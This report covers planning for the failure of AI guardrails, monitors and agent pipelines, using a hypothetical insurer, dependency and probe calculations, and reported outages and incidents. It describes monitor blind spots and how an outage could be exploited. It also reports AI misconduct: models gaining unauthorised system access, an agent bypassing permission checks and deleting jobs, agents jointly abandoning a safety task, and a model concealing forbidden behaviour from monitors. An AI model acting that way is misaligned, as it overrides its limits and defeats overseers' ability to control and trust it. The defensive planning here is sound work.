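# Planning for the Failure of AI Guardrails, Monitors and Agent Pipelines

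## The checks around an AI system and the ways they stop working

AI guardrails and monitors are software that screens what an AI system receives, writes and does. Companies put them around chatbots and other AI products to catch manipulation attempts, leaks of private data, harmful text and actions nobody asked for. Like any software, they break, and an organisation that relies on them needs a plan for the hours or days when one is not working. The plan has to cover what happens to traffic, who takes over the work and how to restore the system. Hospitals have long had such plans for their electronic record systems. The practice is newer for AI, and there is little published evidence on how well it works.

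A *check* is any component that screens, watches or can halt an AI system. A *guardrail* is a check that can block a request, a reply or an action before it takes effect. A *monitor* is a check that reviews activity as it happens or afterwards and raises alerts, usually without blocking. The same software can often do either job. In AISIX, a gateway between applications and AI models, an administrator sets each policy to block or to monitor. According to *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, content passes unchanged under the monitor setting, and the gateway only records what it would have done.

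### One request, from message to refund

A hypothetical insurer's assistant handles 12,000 messages an hour, or 200 a minute. A customer writes that the company charged the March premium twice and asks for a refund.

The message first reaches an input guardrail, which checks for attempts to override the assistant's instructions and for content the insurer does not want the assistant to handle. If the guardrail does not block the message, it enters an *agent pipeline*, a chain of models, tools and permissions that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. A model identifies the customer's request, a tool fetches the payment history, and the model compares the two charges. The pipeline then proposes a tool call, an instruction to another piece of software, to refund $84 to the card on file. An output guardrail checks both the tool call and the reply to the customer before they go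 out. Refunds above $500 also go to a human approval step, where a member of staff accepts or rejects them. Meanwhile, a monitor scans the conversations and the refund log for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as forty refunds to one bank account, and alerts a duty team when it finds one.

Real systems contain much the same parts. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls cover, lists toolkits that moderate input and output text, dedicated screening models such as Meta's Llama Guard, tools that redact sensitive data, and guardrails that compare an agent's sequence of actions with written policy. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that intercept each proposed tool call and either pass it, block it or send back corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and forwards the whole history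 to a person, so the design also depends on someone being on duty.

People are worse at approving an AI system's actions than one might expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it acts, and users approve 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a study environment rather than on their own code, so staff who handle an insurer's real money may well do better. The decline with repetition is more worrying for a planner, because falling back to people means sending them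 more prompts.

### Checks that are themselves models

Some checks, such as those in *GuardianAgentBench*, are plain rules. Many others are classifiers, models that sort text or actions into categories such as safe and unsafe. A classifier runs on servers with limited capacity, and its supplier can replace the version in use. It also has to answer within a time limit because a customer is waiting.

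That time limit shapes the design. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of a guardrail built for production use, compares candidate models with median response times from 81 to 170 milliseconds and chooses one to check both inputs and outputs. Sharing a model keeps the system simple to run, but a fault in it would disable both guardrails at once. This is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several components that were meant to back each other up. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another way to save computing power. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that needs more computing power rechecks whatever the first flags. A burst of suspicious traffic would presumably strain the second stage most.

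Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes in unusual detail how a checking model can fail. In the product's "auto mode", a second model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to the error reference, this model may return no decision because of a rate limit, an overload, a server error, a timeout or a failed connection. The conversation can also grow too long for it to process. A separate safety filter can refuse the reviewing model's request because of something earlier in the conversation, so that one check disables another. In older versions, an expired login token made every request to the reviewing model fail, and auto mode then denied every action it was supposed to check until the token was refreshed.

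None of these faults depends on how good the classifier's judgement is, so testing a guardrail on thousands of difficult examples, as developers usually do, would find none of them. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's blog post, adds two more. Suppliers update hosted guardrails on their own schedule, so the share of traffic a guardrail blocks can change overnight even if the customer changes nothing. Teams also tend to give the guardrail far less server capacity than the main model, so a surge of traffic overwhelms the guardrail first. This is one practitioner's judgement and not a measurement, though the overloads and rate limits in Anthropic's list are what one would expect if it were right.

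### Four ways to lose a check

A visible outage is the easiest failure to recognise, because the check returns errors or nothing at all. OpenAI recorded one on the status page for its Moderation API, which developers use to screen text. Error rates and response times rose, some requests timed out, and the company fixed the problem by adding capacity. If this happened to the insurer's input guardrail at ten in the morning, an engineer would probably know within minutes.

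Slowness is harder to deal with because the check is still working. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets a company connect an outside security service that reviews each tool call before it runs. If the service doesn't respond within one second, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft's announcement. Suppose the insurer used such a service, and a busy afternoon slowed its responses from the usual 0.4 seconds to 1.2 seconds. The service would still examine every refund and might judge every one correctly. But its verdicts would arrive too late to stop any of the refunds, and its own records could still look normal.

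In a *silent failure*, a check stops protecting anything but nothing reports an error. Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse did not run on some 133 million contractor exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026 because a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). A more mundane example is an AISIX guardrail that an administrator has created but not attached to any traffic. The guardrail is valid but inspects nothing. The dashboard labels it "Not attached" and the gateway logs a single warning.

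An ordinary outage can also become silent downstream. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for its Azure OpenAI service explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and returns the usual success code. Only an error entry inside the response shows that no filtering took place. If the insurer's developers never wrote code to look for that entry, the assistant would run unfiltered and nobody would know. The usual remedy for silent failure is a *probe*, a harmless test input that a working check must flag.

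Finally, people switch checks off on purpose, for maintenance, for testing, or because a guardrail has begun to block legitimate customers. Sometimes the supplier does this. Anthropic, for example, can turn auto mode off from its own servers. Users do it too, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

When a check is switched off deliberately, somebody knows it is off, but safety then depends on whatever other protection is in place. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)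 that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it built further protection, including a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Planners can always pause an AI system instead of running it unchecked, but they can easily overlook this option when they are focused on repairing the check.

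### What happens to the traffic

When a check is unavailable, a system that *fails open* lets messages through without it, while one that *fails closed* refuses or holds them. At 12,000 messages an hour, a ten-minute outage of the insurer's input guardrail would leave 2,000 messages either unscreened or unanswered.

Suppliers differ on whether a check should fail open or closed. The outside security check in Copilot Studio fails open by default, though Microsoft lets administrators choose blocking instead. When Claude Code relies on Anthropic's servers to review actions, it denies any action for which the server gives no verdict, and it stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without one. According to tianpan.co, many organisations have never made the choice, because it follows from error-handling code written for other purposes. The check fails open if that code logs the error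 and carries on, and fails closed if it turns every error into a refusal.

A middle ground is a *degraded mode*, a planned, reduced way of working while a component is missing. For instance, the insurer could keep answering questions about policies but hold every refund. Claude Code also has a degraded mode. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session opens in Manual mode and the user approves most actions one at a time. This works because a programmer is present to approve them. When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask, and an action that needs approval then does not run.

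The insurer has far too few staff to review every message. Someone who needs 30 seconds to read and judge a message gets through 120 an hour, so keeping up with the assistant would take 100 people reading without a break. Any degraded mode that relies on human review therefore also has to reduce the number of messages.

### Why hospitals, and where the comparison breaks

There is very little research on organisations that have had to replace a failed AI check with their own staff. Hospitals have faced a related problem for much longer. Their staff use electronic health records to look up histories, order tests and prescribe drugs, and *downtime* is any period in which the record system is wholly or partly unavailable. *Electronic Health Record-Related Safety Concerns* surveyed staff in fully electronic hospitals and found that about 92% of respondents used the system several times a shift,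 and almost half saw a long outage as a severe risk.

Hospitals also write down their fallbacks. A *downtime procedure* is the manual routine that staff follow during downtime, and *reconciliation* means bringing records and decisions made during the outage into the main system and checking them. A comparison cited in the review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that operations took about 10% longer for patients exposed to downtime.

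The parallel with hospital downtime is closer than it may seem, because staff lose a set of checks along with their filing system. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* points out that downtime disables electronic safeguards such as automated verification and decision support. However, the medical literature contains few descriptions of major breakdowns, according to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, which covers a failure lasting several days in a Swedish county of 457,000 people.

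A more serious difficulty is that a guardrail that fails open doesn't interrupt anyone's work. When a record system goes down, a nurse notices at once and the work slows to the pace of people using paper. When a guardrail fails open, the assistant keeps handling 200 messages a minute, including refunds, without its checks, and customers may even get their replies slightly sooner.

The difference in pace is large. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its system for about 90 minutes in the middle of the night, with emergency software ready. Staff issued 22 prescriptions during the shutdown. The insurer's assistant would handle 18,000 messages in the same time.

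Hospital experience is therefore most useful for an insurer that has failed closed, or has stopped its agent and handed the work to staff. In both hospitals and insurers, people are then working without their usual software and may have lost some of the skill they need through lack of use, which is known as *skill decay*. Hospitals offer much less guidance when an agent is still issuing refunds with nothing checking them. The first task is then to stop the agent or limit what it can do.

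## Listing the checks and finding what would take several down at once

A plan for losing a check starts with an *inventory* of all the checks. For each one, it records the harm the check prevents, what it depends on, who owns it, how long the organisation can do without it and what replaces it. Compiling the inventory can take some effort because different teams may have added the checks. For example, engineers may have added the guardrails, the finance department the approval step and the fraud team the monitor. The teams may not have noticed that two of these checks run on the same server.

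The hypothetical insurer's inventory might look like this. Supplier A provides both the assistant's main model and a smaller classifier, and "East" is a region, a group of data centres belonging to one cloud company.

| Check | Harm it prevents | Depends on | Owner | Longest gap | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | Customers overriding the assistant's instructions | Supplier A's classifier; East | Head of the assistant team | 30 minutes | Small classifier on the insurer's own server |
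| Output guardrail | Wrong refunds; private data in replies | Supplier A's classifier; East | Payments risk manager | 5 minutes | Hold all refunds; own-server classifier for replies |
| Human approval above $500 | Large mistaken payments | Approval queue; company login; staff on shift | Claims manager | 1 working day, with large refunds waiting | Sign-off by telephone |
| Monitor | Fraud spread over many small refunds | Supplier A's main model; refund log; East | Fraud duty manager | 4 hours | Hourly count of refunds per account |
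| Refund off switch | Payments continuing after someone spots a fault | Admin console; company login | Payments risk manager | None while refunds are on | Call to the payment processor |

Each owner should be able to order the replacement into use at any hour without asking anyone else, and each needs a deputy.

The longest gap is the hardest column to fill in. Suppose the assistant attempts 240 refunds an hour, averaging $80, and the output guardrail normally blocks 2% of them. Without the guardrail, the insurer would lose about $400 an hour, so it would take more than two days to lose $25,000, the most it can accept. An attacker who discovered the outage could request ten refunds a minute at $499 each, just under the approval limit, and take $25,000 in about five minutes. The insurer can't know in advance whether anyone will exploit an outage, so five minutes is the safer figure to plan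 on.

For the last column, *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives three conditions for a replacement that works when needed: it runs on different infrastructure, someone has tried it beforehand, and switching to it requires no code changes. Cornelißen considers a model on the organisation's own hardware the most independent option. Self-hosting is easier for a guardrail than for the assistant, because a classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects. In the insurer's case, though, one server would replace both guardrails, so at 200 messages a minute it would have to make 400 judgements a minute.

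A trial run is simple to arrange. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can finish the same task through the fallback without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for an engineer. The insurer could remove its classifier in the same way on a quiet morning, with refunds on hold.

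### Reading down the dependency column

The insurer has five checks, but the third column shows that they depend on some of the same things. If Supplier A's classifier fails, both guardrails fail. If East fails, both guardrails and the monitor fail. The approval step and the off switch both need the company login, so a login fault could leave staff unable to approve large refunds or stop small ones.

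Some dependencies lie with a supplier's own suppliers. Cursor, a programming tool from another company, uses Anthropic's Claude models among others. According to Pingoru (2026), a service that records outages, Cursor had a major incident lasting more than two hours in September 2026 because of errors at Anthropic. A software team that kept Cursor as its standby for Claude might have lost both at once. The insurer should therefore ask each supplier whose models it uses, which cloud and region they run in, and what else shares the same login, account and usage limit.

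Shared login services deserve particular attention because one fault can disable several products at once. OpenAI traced one outage to a routine configuration update that stopped an internal service from retrieving user data. Sign-in and other requests then failed across ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the platform that developers use to reach OpenAI's models. A customer who had listed those three products separately in the inventory would still have had a single point of failure.

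### Adding up the downtime

*Availability* is the proportion of time that a component works. A component with 99.5% availability is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. Most people would probably tolerate that from one component, but a request usually passes through several.

A refund at the insurer needs the input guardrail, the main model, the payment-history tool and the output guardrail. Engineers say that such components are *in series*: if any one of them stops, so does the refund. If each has 99.5% availability and they fail independently, the chance that all four are working is

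0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.980

The refund service is therefore available about 98.0% of the time and down for about 14 hours a month.

This calculation assumes that the guardrails fail closed. If they fail open, a missing guardrail doesn't stop the refunds, and the assistant's downtime falls to about 7 hours a month. But the assistant then runs for roughly another 7 hours with at least one guardrail missing, and at 12,000 messages an hour it handles about 85,000 messages in that time.

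Sharing components can reduce total downtime. If one classifier serves as both guardrails, the series has three components instead of four, and downtime drops from 14 hours to just under 11. A manager who tracks only uptime would see an improvement, even though both guardrails now fail whenever the classifier does.

### Why a second supplier helps less than it seems to

The usual way to reduce downtime is *redundancy*, which means having a second component that can do the job of the first. Suppose the insurer buys a second guardrail from another supplier, also with 99.5% availability. Each is down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

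0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of the time, or about 1 minute a month. A single guardrail would be down for 216 minutes.

Independence is a strong assumption. The two suppliers may rent servers from the same cloud company or rely on the same network. The *beta-factor model*, which reliability engineers developed for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, is a simple way to allow for this. It splits each component's failures into two groups. A fraction, written β (beta), comes from causes that disable both components at once, and the rest strike each component separately. If *Q* is the proportion of time that one component is down, then both are down for

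βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that happen to overlap. With Q = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.00002. Together they come to about 22 minutes a month. So if a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the insurer's expected time without either guardrail is about twenty times what the simple calculation gives.

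Nearly all of those 22 minutes come from the first term. A third supplier exposed to the same shared causes would save less than a minute. Reducing β from 10% to 1%, for instance by choosing a supplier in a different cloud, would cut the total to about 3 minutes. A β of 20% would raise the total to 44 minutes. Finding and removing shared dependencies is usually a better use of money than adding another copy.

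The model's 10% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and a buyer has little data for estimating the true figure. The monthly average is misleading, because 22 minutes a month could mean one 90-minute outage every four months. The model also assumes that switching is instantaneous. If the first guardrail fails twice a month and engineers take ten minutes to switch each time, switching alone adds 20 minutes a month, about as much as the shared failures.

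The surviving component must also be able to handle the whole load. OpenAI described an outage in which cloud maintenance took one copy of a regional database out of service. The remaining capacity could not handle the full workload, so requests slowed down or failed. The insurer would have the same problem if it split its 200 messages a minute evenly between two guardrails that could each handle 140. Each would run below its limit until one stopped and the other received all 200.

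### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026 in the United States, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) pointed out that it is unusual for all three to go down together. Many organisations had been treating these services as backups for one another.

The times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Ticong's article, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

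| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | What it affected | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | Mythos and Fable 5 and 5.1; Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | Website, apps, developer access, Grok on X | An outage at a Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | Access for some users on several platforms | A routing error |

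The list of Claude models comes from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's incident record. According to Schoon's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026), users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never reported an outage.

Ticong lined up the incident records and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. They may still have worked for some users during that time. By 15:25, for example, Anthropic listed only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as still affected. The table also simplifies OpenAI's times. The company applied a fix at about 15:17, but its status page then recorded another period of errors.

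None of the companies named a common cause. Observers have suggested shared infrastructure, users moving from one service to the next, and coincidence.

Shared infrastructure is most plausible for Claude and Grok, which failed within about seven minutes of each other. Anthropic rents computing capacity from the company behind Grok. In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the price of one data centre at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI included its "impacted compute partners" in its apology for the Memphis outage but didn't name them. Engadget noted that Anthropic had not said whether its own problem was connected. However, Constantin also reported that SpaceX had rented out the site after failing to make it work for Grok. If Grok runs mainly in other buildings, a single fault would have had to reach more than one of them, perhaps through a shared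 power supply or network.

There is much less to connect ChatGPT with the other two. OpenAI blamed a routing error. According to CircleID, the news site Ars Technica checked Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, whose systems many internet companies share, and found that none had reported a major incident by then.

*ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on the critical blog The AI Downside, suggests that users leaving one service and overloading another may partly explain the outages. Something similar happened during a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, when a surge in requests led the AI search service Perplexity to display an over-capacity message, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). But Grok failed seven minutes after Claude, which is very little time for Claude's users to notice a problem, give up and overwhelm Grok. ChatGPT failed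 80 minutes after Claude, which is slow for a sudden rush of users. ChatGPT's users also reported "404" (page not found) errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Those errors fit a routing fault better than an overload.

These overlaps could plausibly be coincidence. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, or 18 a month. If they were spread evenly, the chance of at least one starting during Claude's outage of nearly three hours would be about 7%. Most of the 18 were probably smaller than the one on 3 September, though, and if OpenAI has only two broad outages a month, the chance falls below 1%. A chance overlap between Claude and Grok is even less likely. Even if Claude had 18 incidents a month, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of a given Grok outage would be about 0.6%. These figures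 are rough, but even with odds this low, a few striking overlaps are bound to occur across years of outages.

It seems most likely that Claude and Grok shared a fault and ChatGPT failed separately. That remains a guess until Anthropic explains its infrastructure issue, and one morning is far too little evidence to estimate β.

The effect on a customer is the same whichever account is right. An insurer running its assistant on Claude Opus, with Grok as a standby, could have lost both by 13:30. With ChatGPT as the standby, it would have had a working model for 80 minutes and then perhaps none until 16:16. The cause matters more afterwards, when the insurer decides whether to change suppliers. If Claude and Grok share a data centre, Grok is a poor standby for Claude, but a coincidence would be no reason to drop either.

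### When a check fails alone

A check can also fail while the model it protects keeps working. This seems to have happened when OpenAI's Moderation API, the text-screening service described earlier, went down. OpenAI named only that service in its incident notice, so developers could presumably still reach the models. Adding capacity fixed the outage, so demand had probably outgrown the servers assigned to moderation.

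A second guardrail is most useful in this kind of outage, because a classifier from another supplier, or on the insurer's own server, would probably have been unaffected. The failure was also partial, so the switching software has to redirect individual requests as well as handle a complete outage. If a fifth of the insurer's screening requests timed out for an hour, 2,400 messages would need the second guardrail while the other 9,600 went through the usual one.

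In July 2026, by contrast, a single fault disrupted both models and a check. OpenAI (2026) explained that an infrastructure provider's maintenance system had mistakenly removed network routes, disrupting traffic in and out of one region. Some users had trouble with ChatGPT, Codex, the developer platform and requests to screen images. The provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in more regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of disruption. The incident lasted almost seven hours. A developer who relied on OpenAI both to interpret customers' photographs and to screen them could have lost both functions at once.

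### Monitors that share a model or a cloud with what they watch

Running a monitor in the same cloud as the assistant is convenient because the data stays in one place and the company has only one supplier to manage. It can also be fairly safe. If the cloud fails completely, the assistant stops along with the monitor, so it can't issue refunds unmonitored.

Partial failures are more dangerous than total ones. The AI Downside reports that on 3 September, Claude's Opus models returned errors while its Sonnet models kept working. Suppose the insurer had run its assistant on Sonnet and its monitor on Opus, so that the stronger model did the monitoring. The assistant would have kept issuing refunds for almost three hours with an unreliable monitor, even though both models came from the same company.

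The monitor's independence from the guardrails matters even more, because the insurer relies on it to catch what they miss. In the inventory, all three depend on East. If East fails while the main model is running in another region, and the guardrails fail open, customers can still get refunds that nothing has checked. The insurer might not find out if the monitor sends its alerts through East. It can't rely on the supplier to report an outage promptly either. IsDown began receiving reports of trouble with ChatGPT 16 minutes before OpenAI announced its outage.

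Using the same model for both jobs can also make both components wrong while they are running normally. A message that persuades the assistant's model that a refund is legitimate may well persuade the same model when it reads the conversation as a monitor. The beta-factor formula shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose a guardrail and a monitor each miss 5% of fraudulent refunds. If their mistakes are independent, 2.5 frauds in every 1,000 get past both. If a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause, the figure is 7, and if half do, it is about 26. For two copies of one model, the share could easily be around half or higher.

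The insurer could move its monitor to a different supplier's model in a different cloud. That would require a second contract and sending customers' conversations to another company, which its privacy team may not like. A cheaper addition is a short program on the insurer's own server that counts refunds to each bank account and texts the duty team if there are more than three in an hour. It would miss most kinds of fraud that a model could recognise, but it doesn't depend on Supplier A or East, and nothing a customer writes can change how it works.

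## Noticing that a check has stopped working

The hypothetical insurer can go five minutes without its output guardrail, but that limit means little if nobody notices that the guardrail has stopped. Errors and timeouts are usually noticed quickly, but a silent failure can last for months, as one did at Anthropic.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

The 133 million unfiltered exchanges mentioned earlier came from platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Exchanges there went unfiltered for eleven months, starting in May 2025, when the company first deployed models with classifiers designed to block help with biological weapons. The public learned of this in August 2026 from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

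Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, according to The Next Web, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out someone seeking a biological weapon. The internal setting that caused the failure had turned off logging as well as blocking, so reviewers received nothing from the platforms, which is also what they would have received if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

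In a second incident on the same platforms, noticing the problem took much longer than containing it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use. The access had been open for several weeks, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### What the later review found

Once Anthropic knew about the classifier gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful material out of a model. The remaining 62 had neither explanation.

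Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material that could have legitimate or harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring, but the review depends heavily on Sonnet 5. The staff read only transcripts that the model had flagged, so they could find its false alarms but not the harmful conversations it had missed. Anthropic can estimate those misses from the red-teaming transcripts, because it knows that the testers were asking for harmful material and can calculate what share of their attempts the model flagged.

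The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions how reassuring short conversations are, because someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in a single exchange. thezvi still accepts Anthropic's overall rating of the biological risk as low.

That rating corrects an earlier one. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a rating of "very low" for the risk that its models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It now rates the risk at that time as "low". The February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms, so nobody had asked whether the classifiers were running there. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps it doesn't know about. That is probably the most important finding for anyone planning around a failed check because, although this gap seems to have done little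 harm, nothing in the company's normal operations had revealed it.

### An agent that no monitor covered

The August report also describes a group of AI agents that Anthropic found only because one of them caused damage. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring that employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs.

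Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident and that the agent had meant to remove nothing but its own jobs. It can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. If the agent had copied a file instead, there might have been nothing to notice.

The company has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The insurer could look for similar gaps in its own monitoring by listing every person and program able to issue a refund, then comparing that list with the accounts its monitor covers. It should repeat this whenever someone gains access.

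*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, describes two more failures that automated systems did not catch. In one, several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One agent had concerns about the task, decided to stop looking for new methods and wrote this down. Others read the note and did the same. Their automated scores still looked normal, and three days passed before a person noticed the slow progress and opened the notebook.

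The other failure lasted for several generations of models. Anthropic wanted to keep out of its training data a published set of conversations in which a model had faked good behaviour. It used a marker on the web pages, a blocklist and a filter for similar text. But people had copied the conversations before the marker existed, the filter mostly compared new text with the wrong material, and teams disagreed about who was responsible for what. Anthropic discovered the problem while investigating odd behaviour in a new model.

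These cases show that several layers of protection can fail at a well-funded safety company without any of them raising an alarm. They can't be used to estimate how often alarms work, because a failure that an alarm catches in ten minutes is unlikely to appear in a risk report.

### Checks that still run but no longer work

A check can also keep returning verdicts after they have become useless. Some safety classifiers read the main model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers it converts text into. This saves computing power because the model has already produced the numbers. But the classifier was trained on the numbers from one version of the model, and an update can change what they mean.

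The usual measure of such a classifier is *ROC-AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores 50%.

In a 2026 experiment, small shifts in a model's internal representations cut a safety classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance, while its confidence fell by only 14%. After a fall of that size, a classifier that had averaged 90% confidence would still average about 77%. An engineer who saw 77% on a dashboard might well attribute the drop to a change in the traffic.

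Some updates will move the representations more than others, so an update won't necessarily ruin a classifier. But given the experiment, a team should treat each update to the main model as a change to the classifier too, and test both before customers use them. The test needs examples that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, because the classifier's own confidence is a poor guide.

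The test can be small if it only has to detect a collapse in accuracy. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples and a pass mark of 70%, a classifier no better than chance would pass less than 2% of the time, and one that was still 85% accurate would fail about 1% of the time. To distinguish 85% accuracy from 80% about as reliably, the team would need roughly 500 examples of each kind. The small test is small enough to run every day, which helps when a supplier updates its models without warning.

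Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a related weakness. They could become less effective after a model update even if nobody has changed them. Anthropic found that the systems scoring its models during training sometimes had access to that reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. According to the blog post on its risk report, this happened most with Claude Mythos Preview, which was also noticeably better at concealing forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. This is only one model, and the link may not be causal.

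### How often to send a probe

The most direct way to find a silent failure is to send a probe. Anthropic was unintentionally doing something similar in those 378 red-teaming transcripts, where testers tried to get harmful material out of a model and the classifiers blocked none of it. If the testers had known to expect a block and to report when none came, the first few attempts could have exposed the gap.

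Regular probes would have limited the failure to hours. Eleven months is about 8,000 hours, so 133 million exchanges is about 17,000 an hour. Suppose Anthropic had sent one probe an hour through the contractor platforms, with an alarm after two misses in a row. In the worst case, the classifier would have stopped working just after catching a probe, and the second miss would have set off the alarm two hours later. About 33,000 exchanges would have gone unchecked, roughly one four-thousandth of the actual number.

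Waiting for a second miss reduces false alarms. Suppose a working classifier catches a particular probe 95% of the time. It misses one probe in 20, so an alarm on every miss would go off more than once a day with nothing wrong. If misses are independent, the chance that any given pair of probes both get through is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one in 400. The table shows how the choice of rule affects an hourly probe on the contractor platforms.

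| Alarm after | Most exchanges left unchecked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss | 17,000 | 1.2 a day |
| 2 misses in a row | 33,000 | 1 every 17 days |
| 3 misses in a row | 50,000 | 1 a year |

The exposure figures assume steady traffic. If contractors are three times as busy during the working day, a failure at that time would let through up to three times as many exchanges. The false-alarm figures depend on how the probes are worded. A classifier that misses a sentence once will often miss it again, so each probe should be worded differently. A second probe can then follow a minute after the first miss instead of an hour, which roughly halves the exposure under the two-miss rule without adding false alarms.

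The insurer needs to move much faster. To stay within the output guardrail's five minutes, it might send a probe every minute and raise the alarm after two misses in a row. That leaves about three minutes to put refunds on hold. If a working guardrail catches the probe 95% of the time, the duty team would get three or four false alarms a day and would probably soon ignore them. A blatant probe that the guardrail catches 99.9% of the time would cause about one false alarm every two years.

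A badly weakened guardrail may still catch a blatant probe, so the insurer needs the labelled test as well. It should send the probe every minute to confirm that the guardrail is running, and run the 40 examples every day to confirm that the guardrail can still tell good messages from bad. The harmless examples matter because a guardrail that blocks everything would catch every probe.

### Making a probe realistic

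The output guardrail's probe could be a proposed refund of $84 to an account that doesn't match the customer's. It should go through the same servers and settings as a real refund, but to a test account where no money can move if the guardrail misses it. The guardrail must not be able to recognise it as a test. If an engineer adds a rule to block anything labelled as a test, the guardrail will keep blocking the probe even after the classifier that runs after that rule has failed.

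For a monitor, the insurer should count a probe as caught only when the alert reaches the duty team. Otherwise the monitor could pass its probes while its warning about forty suspicious refunds goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. The program that sends the probes can also fail, so a separate system should receive a message after each successful probe and raise the alarm if the messages stop. That system should run outside East, the cloud region that hosts the guardrails and the monitor.

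Probes can easily miss a fault that affects only part of a service. In 2025, three infrastructure bugs that arrived close together caused this kind of problem with the quality of Anthropic's models. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the company runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, each needing its own adjustments. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, user complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but their connection with a routine change in how the company distributed requests wasn't immediately obvious. Anthropic responded by making its quality tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

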